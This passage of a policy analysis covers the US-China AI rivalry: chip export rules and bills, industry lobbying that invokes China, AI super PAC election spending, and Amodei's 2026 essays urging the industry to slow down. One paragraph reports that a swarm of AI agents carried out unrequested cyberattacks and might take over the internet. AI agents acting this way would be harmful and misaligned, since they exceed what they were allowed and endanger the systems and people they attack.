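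If Chinese companies rely on distillation as much as the agencies say, they will find it easier to keep up with American companies than to overtake them. But they can also use each better American model to improve their own, so building models faster would do little to lengthen the American lead unless American companies could also stop others from copying them.

### Chip policy tightens again

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap, Introl reports. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued guidance on buying chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they were,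 still needed licenses to buy advanced chips. The guidance did not stop them from renting chips.

In November, the administration restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The rule also applies if a data center buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing up a large cluster. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts at many unconnected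 sites, which would be more useful for running a model than for training one.

The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that chips would be diverted. American companies can still supply their own data centers there if they file monthly reports. Online shops and social media companies can keep using rented chips for recommendation systems.

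In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write BIS's rules. BIS also said the United States was still committed to "the global adoption of American technology". The administration was still pursuing the market race, but it no longer trusted data center owners abroad to keep Chinese customers away from the chips.

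Members of Congress wanted to go further, and in July 2026 they moved to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A similar measure had failed the year before, when Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

This time a scandal helped the bills. Huang resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Officials also allege that the former executive is a Chinese spy. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In early December Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

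| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules |

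The details in the table come from Faisal. All three bills were in the House's final version of the defense bill by December 9, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would almost have to sign it because he wanted the military spending. Even these bills would not fully restore Biden's policy, because officials could still approve H200 sales case by case unless Congress stepped in.

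### Biden and Trump compared

| | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI chips for China | Barred | Barred |
| H200-class chips for China | Presumed refusal | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Chips for other countries | Caps for most of them, never enforced | Export promotion, with licenses for five more countries since November 2026 |
| Federal rules on developers | Report large training runs and safety tests | Revoked |
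| State AI laws | Left in place | Attempts to override them |
| Data centers | Federal land | Federal land and faster permits |

Biden and Trump both assumed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and both wanted more data centers and more AI in the armed forces. Neither let China buy the best chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward wider export controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The H200 decision was the largest step toward loosening them.

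The sharpest reversal was over regulation. Biden's officials thought that testing and reporting could help the United States stay ahead safely, while Trump's thought that such rules would slow the country down. China's progress was consistent with either view. Trump still kept some of the testing. His administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but the office continued to test frontier models for national security risks.

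Trump's chip policy has moved closer to Biden's. Trump's officials first rejected Biden's plan to control chip sales across most of the world. The November rule formally repealed that plan but brought back worldwide limits on who may use American chips, this time aimed at Chinese customers instead of whole countries. Sacks had expected to keep the chips out of Chinese hands by counting server racks, but the government now had to find out who was renting the chips.

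## Which companies and lobby groups promote it, and what do they ask for?

Nvidia and Anthropic both tell the American government that the country must beat China in AI, but Nvidia concludes that it should be allowed to sell chips to Chinese customers, while Anthropic concludes that the government should stop such sales. Other companies have cited the same rivalry to oppose antitrust bills, privacy rules and safety testing, and to ask for military contracts, more electricity and freer use of copyrighted work.

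### Meta and the antitrust bills

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about a scandal in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, according to Transformer. If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." A news photographer photographed his notes, which included a prepared answer to questions about breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

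Two years earlier Zuckerberg had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government, which blocks Facebook. He started calling China a threat once that effort had failed and Congress had become the bigger danger to his company. In 2021 Facebook shut down its facial recognition system over privacy concerns, which suggests that it was not very worried about losing to China in that field.

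Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second in command, made the antitrust argument openly in 2019. She said people who worried about the power of American technology companies should also worry about Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up." But the Chinese government soon took antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies.

In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, opposed four antitrust bills in the House as threats to national security. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) lists CCIA's objections. One bill would have limited acquisitions of competitors by these companies but not by foreign rivals. Another would have made large platforms work with competing services, which CCIA said could force them to share data with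 foreign companies.

Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a letter that month, warning that the bills could hurt the United States in its technology race with China. A week after the letter became public, Politico reported that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. These ties don't show that anyone paid them to sign, and former officials often join think tanks and advisory boards that take corporate money. But the letter was valuable because the signatories seemed independent, and members of Congress who read it should have known about the ties.

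President Biden had already rejected the argument in an executive order that July, writing that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization." But Congress passed none of the four bills that CCIA had attacked. It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed, because the companies also lobbied against the bills on many other grounds.

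The rivalry also came up in debates about privacy. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to parts of a federal privacy bill, arguing that the United States was in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI." The AI Now Institute replied that China had been passing its own data protection laws, so Chinese companies were not free to use personal data however they liked. The institute didn't claim that those laws were adequate or always enforced.

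Meta, formerly Facebook, also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. In 2025 the group ran advertisements on Facebook and television saying that the country was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge." Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." Meta and other companies wanted Congress to override such laws, but it twice failed to pass a measure doing so that year.

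Kelly has since claimed that Chinese propagandists are running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. OpenAI did uncover a China-linked operation that tried to exploit worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centers, but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity." OpenAI needs data centers itself and had little reason to play the operation down, so American opposition to them looks mostly domestic.

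### OpenAI's wish list

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every policy proposal. In a passage that Abiri quotes, the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030."

OpenAI asked the government to speed up data center construction and to use more AI itself. It wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of state rules, which it said might "undermine" national security. It also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would use it anyway. The company had a lot of money at stake in that last request because publishers were suing it over articles it had used to train ChatGPT.

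The copyright argument has some force, because a court ruling against OpenAI would raise costs for American developers but not for Chinese ones. But paying for books and articles is different from losing access to them, and a company that can afford tens of billions of dollars of chips can probably afford some licenses. The copyright argument would also excuse American companies from almost any law that Chinese companies ignore.

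The Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted on data centers, government use and state laws, but did not address copyright. OpenAI may have had little influence on the plan, since Trump had set its goal before the company submitted its comments.

OpenAI's attitude to regulation changed between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." The release of impressive Chinese models in the meantime could explain the change, as could the fact that states had begun to write laws that would bind OpenAI.

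Google described a "global AI competition" in its own comments and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A month earlier, two of its executives had written that "democracies should lead" in AI, and the company had dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons. Google made that promise in 2018 after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, and the restriction had kept it out of a growing market.

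Anthropic also appealed to the race. It supported the administration's aim of strengthening "America's dominance" and warned that an electricity shortage might push American developers overseas, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. It also asked the government to remove obstacles to the rapid deployment of AI. Its requests on energy were much the same as OpenAI's, despite its reputation for caution.

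### Andreessen Horowitz and California's safety bill

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and the West does not.

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz used that argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer calls the bill the first American proposal of its kind. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

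The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. That objection did not concern China, so the China argument may not have persuaded him, even though Andreessen Horowitz got the outcome it wanted.

The firm's argument was also weak. Only a few very rich companies were training models large enough to fall under SB 1047, and most of them already tested their models before release. The bill would have slowed them down somewhat and exposed them to lawsuits. For China to take the lead as a result, the delays and legal risk would have had to outweigh America's large advantage in chips and money.

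### Palantir and Scale AI

Palantir sells data analysis and AI software to armed forces, and Scale AI prepares the data that developers use to train models. Both asked for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said "We have to dominate," presenting the choice as American ownership of AI or ownership by China and Russia.

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That could only have been true of government spending, because American companies were investing far more than Chinese ones. He also said that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare "wins."

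The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Scale AI won a deal worth up to $249 million in 2022, and Palantir later won one worth up to $10 billion. Wang testified before the subcommittee in 2023, a year after Scale AI won its deal, so it is hard to credit the deal to his testimony.

Wang's full-page advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War" ran in the Washington Post on January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration. It included a code that linked to a letter with a five-point plan. By then the administration needed little persuading. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, who was about to join the State Department, had advised Karp and had promoted the AGI "Manhattan Project" on a congressional commission. Peter Thiel, a founder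 of Palantir, had given $15 million to support Vice President JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

Transformer, which lists these connections, also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. The fund raised $239 million, so no single gift can have bought much influence. The appointments probably mattered more, because they put people who already saw AI as a race in charge of AI policy.

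### Nvidia against Anthropic

Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed tighter controls. Nvidia stands to gain from looser controls because China is one of the largest markets for chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not deny that there is a race. At a CSIS event in December 2025, he said that China had twice as much energy as the United States but that American chips were "generations ahead," according to the blogger Van Tran (2025). He added that anyone who thought China couldn't manufacture was "missing a big idea." China's strength in energy is a reason to build more American power stations, which would let Nvidia sell more chips at home. Huang also wants to sell chips in China before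 Huawei takes the market, because of China's potential in chipmaking.

Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports to China. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He has believed for years that such AI is important, but the policy would also help his company by holding back Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers.

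Neither company has won outright, since Nvidia's best chips remain barred from China but the H200 does not.

| Company | What it asked for in order to beat China | What it stood to gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No breakup; no patchwork of state AI laws | Keeping its businesses together; fewer rules | Antitrust bills failed; so did preemption in Congress |
| OpenAI | Data centers, preemption, freer use of copyrighted work | Faster growth, fewer rules and lawsuits | Help with data centers; an executive order against state laws; nothing on copyright in the Action Plan |
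| Andreessen Horowitz | No mandatory safety testing in California | Lower costs and risks for the companies it invests in | Veto in 2024 |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Contracts | Larger budgets and several contracts |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China | Chinese customers | H200 sales allowed, but few made |
| Anthropic | No advanced chips for China | Weaker rivals and more chips for American buyers | Best chips still barred |

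### Election money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its affiliated super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

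Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25 million for the first three months of 2026 in a filing with the Federal Election Commission. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. But a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed later counted only $75.8 million across the three super PACs. Some of the difference may be money promised but not yet received, or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

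The rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards and for more openness from AI companies. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, puts Anthropic's contribution at $20 million as of June and says that the nonprofit received another $30 million from undisclosed sources.

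Meta set up separate committees. According to the same tracker, two of them held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant in June 2026, while Meta's committees for state races in Texas and Illinois had spent $1.9 million.

The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

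After that, the industry shifted its money away from close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. He writes for The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, but he used official filings and independent ratings of how close each race was. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

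Citing a count by Molly White of Citation Needed, Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a combined total of $250 million for the two industries, most of it from cryptocurrency. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), found that crypto and AI super PACs won races they were almost certain to win, but most of the money they spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. The AI groups that favor regulation did not do much better. Public First backed Bores and a losing Republican in Alabama, though it also opposed a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. The Guardrails Alliance, which also favors regulation, spent $612,000 against a North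 Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost too.

The AI industry's money failed to protect its favored candidates in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans in close races would therefore have struggled whoever paid for their advertisements, so Public First oversimplified when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

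It is unclear how often these campaigns mentioned China, because the trackers cover spending and candidates but not messages. Leading the Future featured China prominently when it introduced itself to the public, and China became the main subject of a social media campaign by the nonprofit Build American AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, says the nonprofit first paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. It then offered them money, in some cases $5,000 for a TikTok video, to warn that Chinese progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and security.

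Some election advertisements were quite different. In Kansas, a conservative group called the Alliance for a Better Future, which supported a losing candidate, promoted AI by warning that the left-wing politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit."

Leading the Future has also made its advertising hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's findings, says the network paid more than $30 million to new Delaware companies, which then bought advertising, consulting and other services. A watchdog group complained in May that this hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

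### Is it a sales pitch?

One American official said that about Altman, who in 2017 privately warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking for billions of dollars. The wider record supports the suspicion, because nearly every company in the table asked for something that would have helped its business even if China had no AI industry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

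Several companies also changed their position when their interests changed. Zuckerberg, for example, courted Beijing before warning against it. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies more broadly began looking for customers abroad once chip controls could do no more to raise their profits.

Companies may also have influenced how politicians talk about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often brought up hostility between countries. They linked American values to developing AI with few restrictions, and several senators then made the same link. But senators had been hearing about Chinese AI from Eric Schmidt's commission and the Pentagon for years, so they may have been repeating what they already believed.

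Profit alone doesn't explain every case well. The biggest policy the race has produced, the ban on selling the best chips to China, cost Nvidia and American makers of chipmaking equipment a great deal of business. Officials and think tank researchers did most of the work of developing it. AMD competes with Nvidia and would gain from looser rules, yet its chief executive, Lisa Su, said at an Axios event in 2025 that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled." She may partly have been trying to stay on good terms with the government, which decides on AMD's export licenses.

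Wang is also hard to classify. He co-wrote the paper against a Manhattan Project for AGI, even though such a project could have brought enormous contracts to companies like Scale AI. He still favored other kinds of competition that would benefit his company.

Anthropic pays for campaigns to regulate its own industry, which looks like the clearest example of a company acting against its interest. The rules could slow Anthropic down, and its political spending has made enemies of powerful people. Critics can reply that large companies cope with rules more easily than small ones, and that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win business customers. Those benefits are real but uncertain. Anthropic's support for chip controls is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the controls serve its interests as well as fitting its beliefs.

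Most of this evidence fits people who believe what they say and also profit from it, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does through his hedge fund. Someone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power has good reason to start or join an AI company, and will then meet mostly people who agree. Financial interest can also shape a sincere belief. Nvidia executives hear every day about Huawei's progress, and Anthropic executives hear about DeepSeek's, so each may come to believe that the policy that helps their company is also the right one for the country.

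*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, concludes that the idea comes largely from state officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies. It treats commercial interest as one of several objections that critics raise. This fits the chronology, since Robert Work was making the military case inside the Pentagon years before Zuckerberg testified. Companies mostly took up the idea later and found new uses for it.

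The critics are less independent of one another than they look. Transformer's article, the fullest account of the industry's role, draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder has close links to Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper and quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. Abiri also relies on him in arguing that the race survives because it serves powerful interests. Abiri teaches at a law school of Peking University. The AI Now Institute, another critic, campaigns against the power of large technology companies. This doesn't make the critics wrong, and the corporate statements they quote are on the public record, but their judgments about motive deserve as much caution as the companies'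 judgments about China.

A company's warning about China, sincere or not, is therefore poor evidence on its own, and it makes more sense to ask how each request would affect the competition between the two countries. Chip controls affect it directly, because a laboratory with fewer chips can train fewer models. Copyright and state discrimination laws affect it much less directly, and antitrust enforcement might even help the United States, since breaking up a dominant company could produce more innovation. Companies rarely estimate how much ground the United States would lose if the government refused their requests.

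## How far do American leaders agree?

Most American leaders who speak about AI agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they disagree about what that requires. They come closest to agreement on chips. In the House, members of both parties supported measures on chip tracking (42 to 0 in committee) and rented chips (369 to 22).

Tarun Chhabra (2025), by then at Anthropic, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American military, economic and scientific leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier". He said that winning took energy, talent and computing power, and that China was well behind only in computing power, which gave the committee a reason to concentrate on chips. Yet Congress and the president have disagreed even about chips, since Trump allowed sales of the H200 while many members of Congress wanted tighter limits.

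Committee reports show the same broad agreement about China. In April 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". A year earlier, two Democratic and two Republican senators had published a plan for AI policy. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the NSCAI's spending target for civilian AI research, though federal spending has fallen far short of it.

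The race has been a much less effective argument for loosening regulation. In 2025, the Senate rejected a proposal to block state AI laws by 99 to 1. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had supported the proposal, voted with the majority once it was clearly going to fail. Still, Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and the threat from China did not unite them behind the proposal.

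### The case for a decisive lead

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote one of the fullest defenses of the competitive view, a report for CNAS called *Promethean Rivalry*. He compares AI to nuclear weapons and space flight, which raised moral questions and brought prestige as well as power. He expects AI to do the same in several areas: how armies fight, how states control or serve their citizens, how people alter human genes, and how the world handles catastrophic accidents and misuse.

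Drexel thinks the two countries ought to cooperate in all these areas but sees little chance that they will. He argues that they want opposite things on surveillance, and he points to China's record of "grotesque" genetic research and control over reproduction. He thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, despite the Chinese government's regulations.

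Drexel concludes that even a near tie would be dangerous, because if China will not accept limits and neither country is clearly ahead, each will be tempted to lower its standards to keep up. He argues that a large lead would give the United States more power to shape the rules. Safety advocates fear such a race, but Drexel replies that it has already begun and that nobody has a better workable alternative.

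Drexel also thinks that American warnings about human extinction backfire abroad. Many developing countries want AI for economic growth and suspect that safety rules would hold them back, and China encourages that suspicion. He therefore argues that spreading American AI may do more for safety than a limited treaty with Beijing. He would still keep talking to other governments about military AI and nuclear command systems and, more discreetly, about AI safety. He also wants the United States and its partners to set up a fund for technology that strengthens democracy, equal to 15 percent of what China spends each year on technology for authoritarian control.

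Drexel's argument is harder to dismiss than Leopold Aschenbrenner's because it doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon or on a permanent lead. But it requires the leading country to use its advantage to keep standards high, which competition among American companies would make harder. Some of the history Drexel cites also weakens his argument. He notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage was short-lived, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space despite their fierce rivalry.

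### The dissenters

In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project alleged that China was running a propaganda campaign and said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

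Kelly's charge and the one about "schmoozing" concerned the company Sanders kept and whom his views might help, and neither addressed his point that some dangers from AI cross borders. Bessent did answer that point, but American standards would make AI safer only if they were good. The administration was less hostile to talks than these attacks suggest. Soon after the panel, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading them.

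Some specialists on China object to the race for different reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace fears that the more often Americans repeat the story of a race to AGI, the less officials will notice what China is actually doing. He and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning. The two reply that "artificial intelligence is winning", because neither country is ready for what is coming.

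Samm Sacks of New America asks whose agendas the rivalry serves. She wants Americans to see China as a society with competing interests and real internal debate, which they can do without trusting the Communist Party. The participants in that debate include the Chinese advocates of safety guardrails who found the Action Plan's talk of dominance unhelpful.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the problem to a change in Washington. In 2021 and 2022, officials concerned about advanced AI worried mostly about misuse by anyone. They then shifted their focus to China and the "unspecified advantages" it might gain by reaching AGI first. China could in principle have been a partner in preventing misuse, but not in a policy meant to slow it down.

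Populist Republicans often distrust both China and the AI companies. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology and joint AI research with China. But he also opposed the attempt to override state AI laws, and that September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of the most advanced models. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went further in October 2025 by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed it too.

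Hawley is among the members of Congress most hostile to China, yet he supports testing. His position shows that a politician can believe the United States is in a rivalry with China without drawing the same conclusions from it as the AI industry.

### September 2026

The largest public argument so far about whether to slow down AI development began inside the industry, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He warned that the leading laboratories were racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his announcement, which had 172 million views.

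Four days later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

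He did not want companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

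Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with Amodei. Others thought Amodei was the wrong person to lead the effort. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

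Trump answered on September 13 that the United States was ahead of China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that the government could add some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things he said would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

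Leaders in Congress split by party on regulating AI more than they had over chips. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails" but that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act so that "we can slow down" AI development. AsiaOne noted that neither man proposed specific measures. By September 22, Johnson was saying that a moratorium would hand China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

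### The summit and the accord

China's leader, Xi Jinping, met Trump at the White House on September 24, during a three-day summit. Some American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a breakthrough on AI, but Trump said afterward that "we didn't spend that much time talking about it." He indicated that the AI discussion was largely about his decision to rename the technology "super intelligence". The White House announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment.

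*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes Trump telling reporters on September 26 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also rejected cooperation with China on AI because, he said, a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to its rival. A channel for reporting incidents is compatible with these remarks, because each country can warn the other about an accident without sharing its technology or slowing down.

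Three days later Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei has since written that the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

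By agreeing to the accord, Trump accepted some checks on AI, which was a real concession from a president who had just called the warnings a hoax. The concession was limited, because the companies had joined voluntarily and auditors can find problems at a company without making it slow down. Trump continued to reject any limit on the pace of AI development.

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the development of the most advanced models.

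### What Amodei's essays say about China

In September Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", in a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He warned that if they slowed down more, projects linked to the party would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he warned, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead.

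He also asked the United States to extend its lead by ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on smuggling and on the remote use of chips, stopping unauthorized distillation, and protecting AI laboratories better. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

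In November Amodei again rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He praised the White House for setting up the incident channel and summarized his policy toward China as coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answered worries about China by saying that the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed the three chip bills then before Congress.

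This was consistent with Dario Amodei's "entente strategy" of 2024 and with what he and his company, Anthropic, had said since. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, and preferred the one in which democracies had a "commanding lead" to the one in which China was close behind. In a June essay, summarized in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and shut out its adversaries. By September he had changed his mind about how fast the leading country should go, but he still wanted that country to be the United States.

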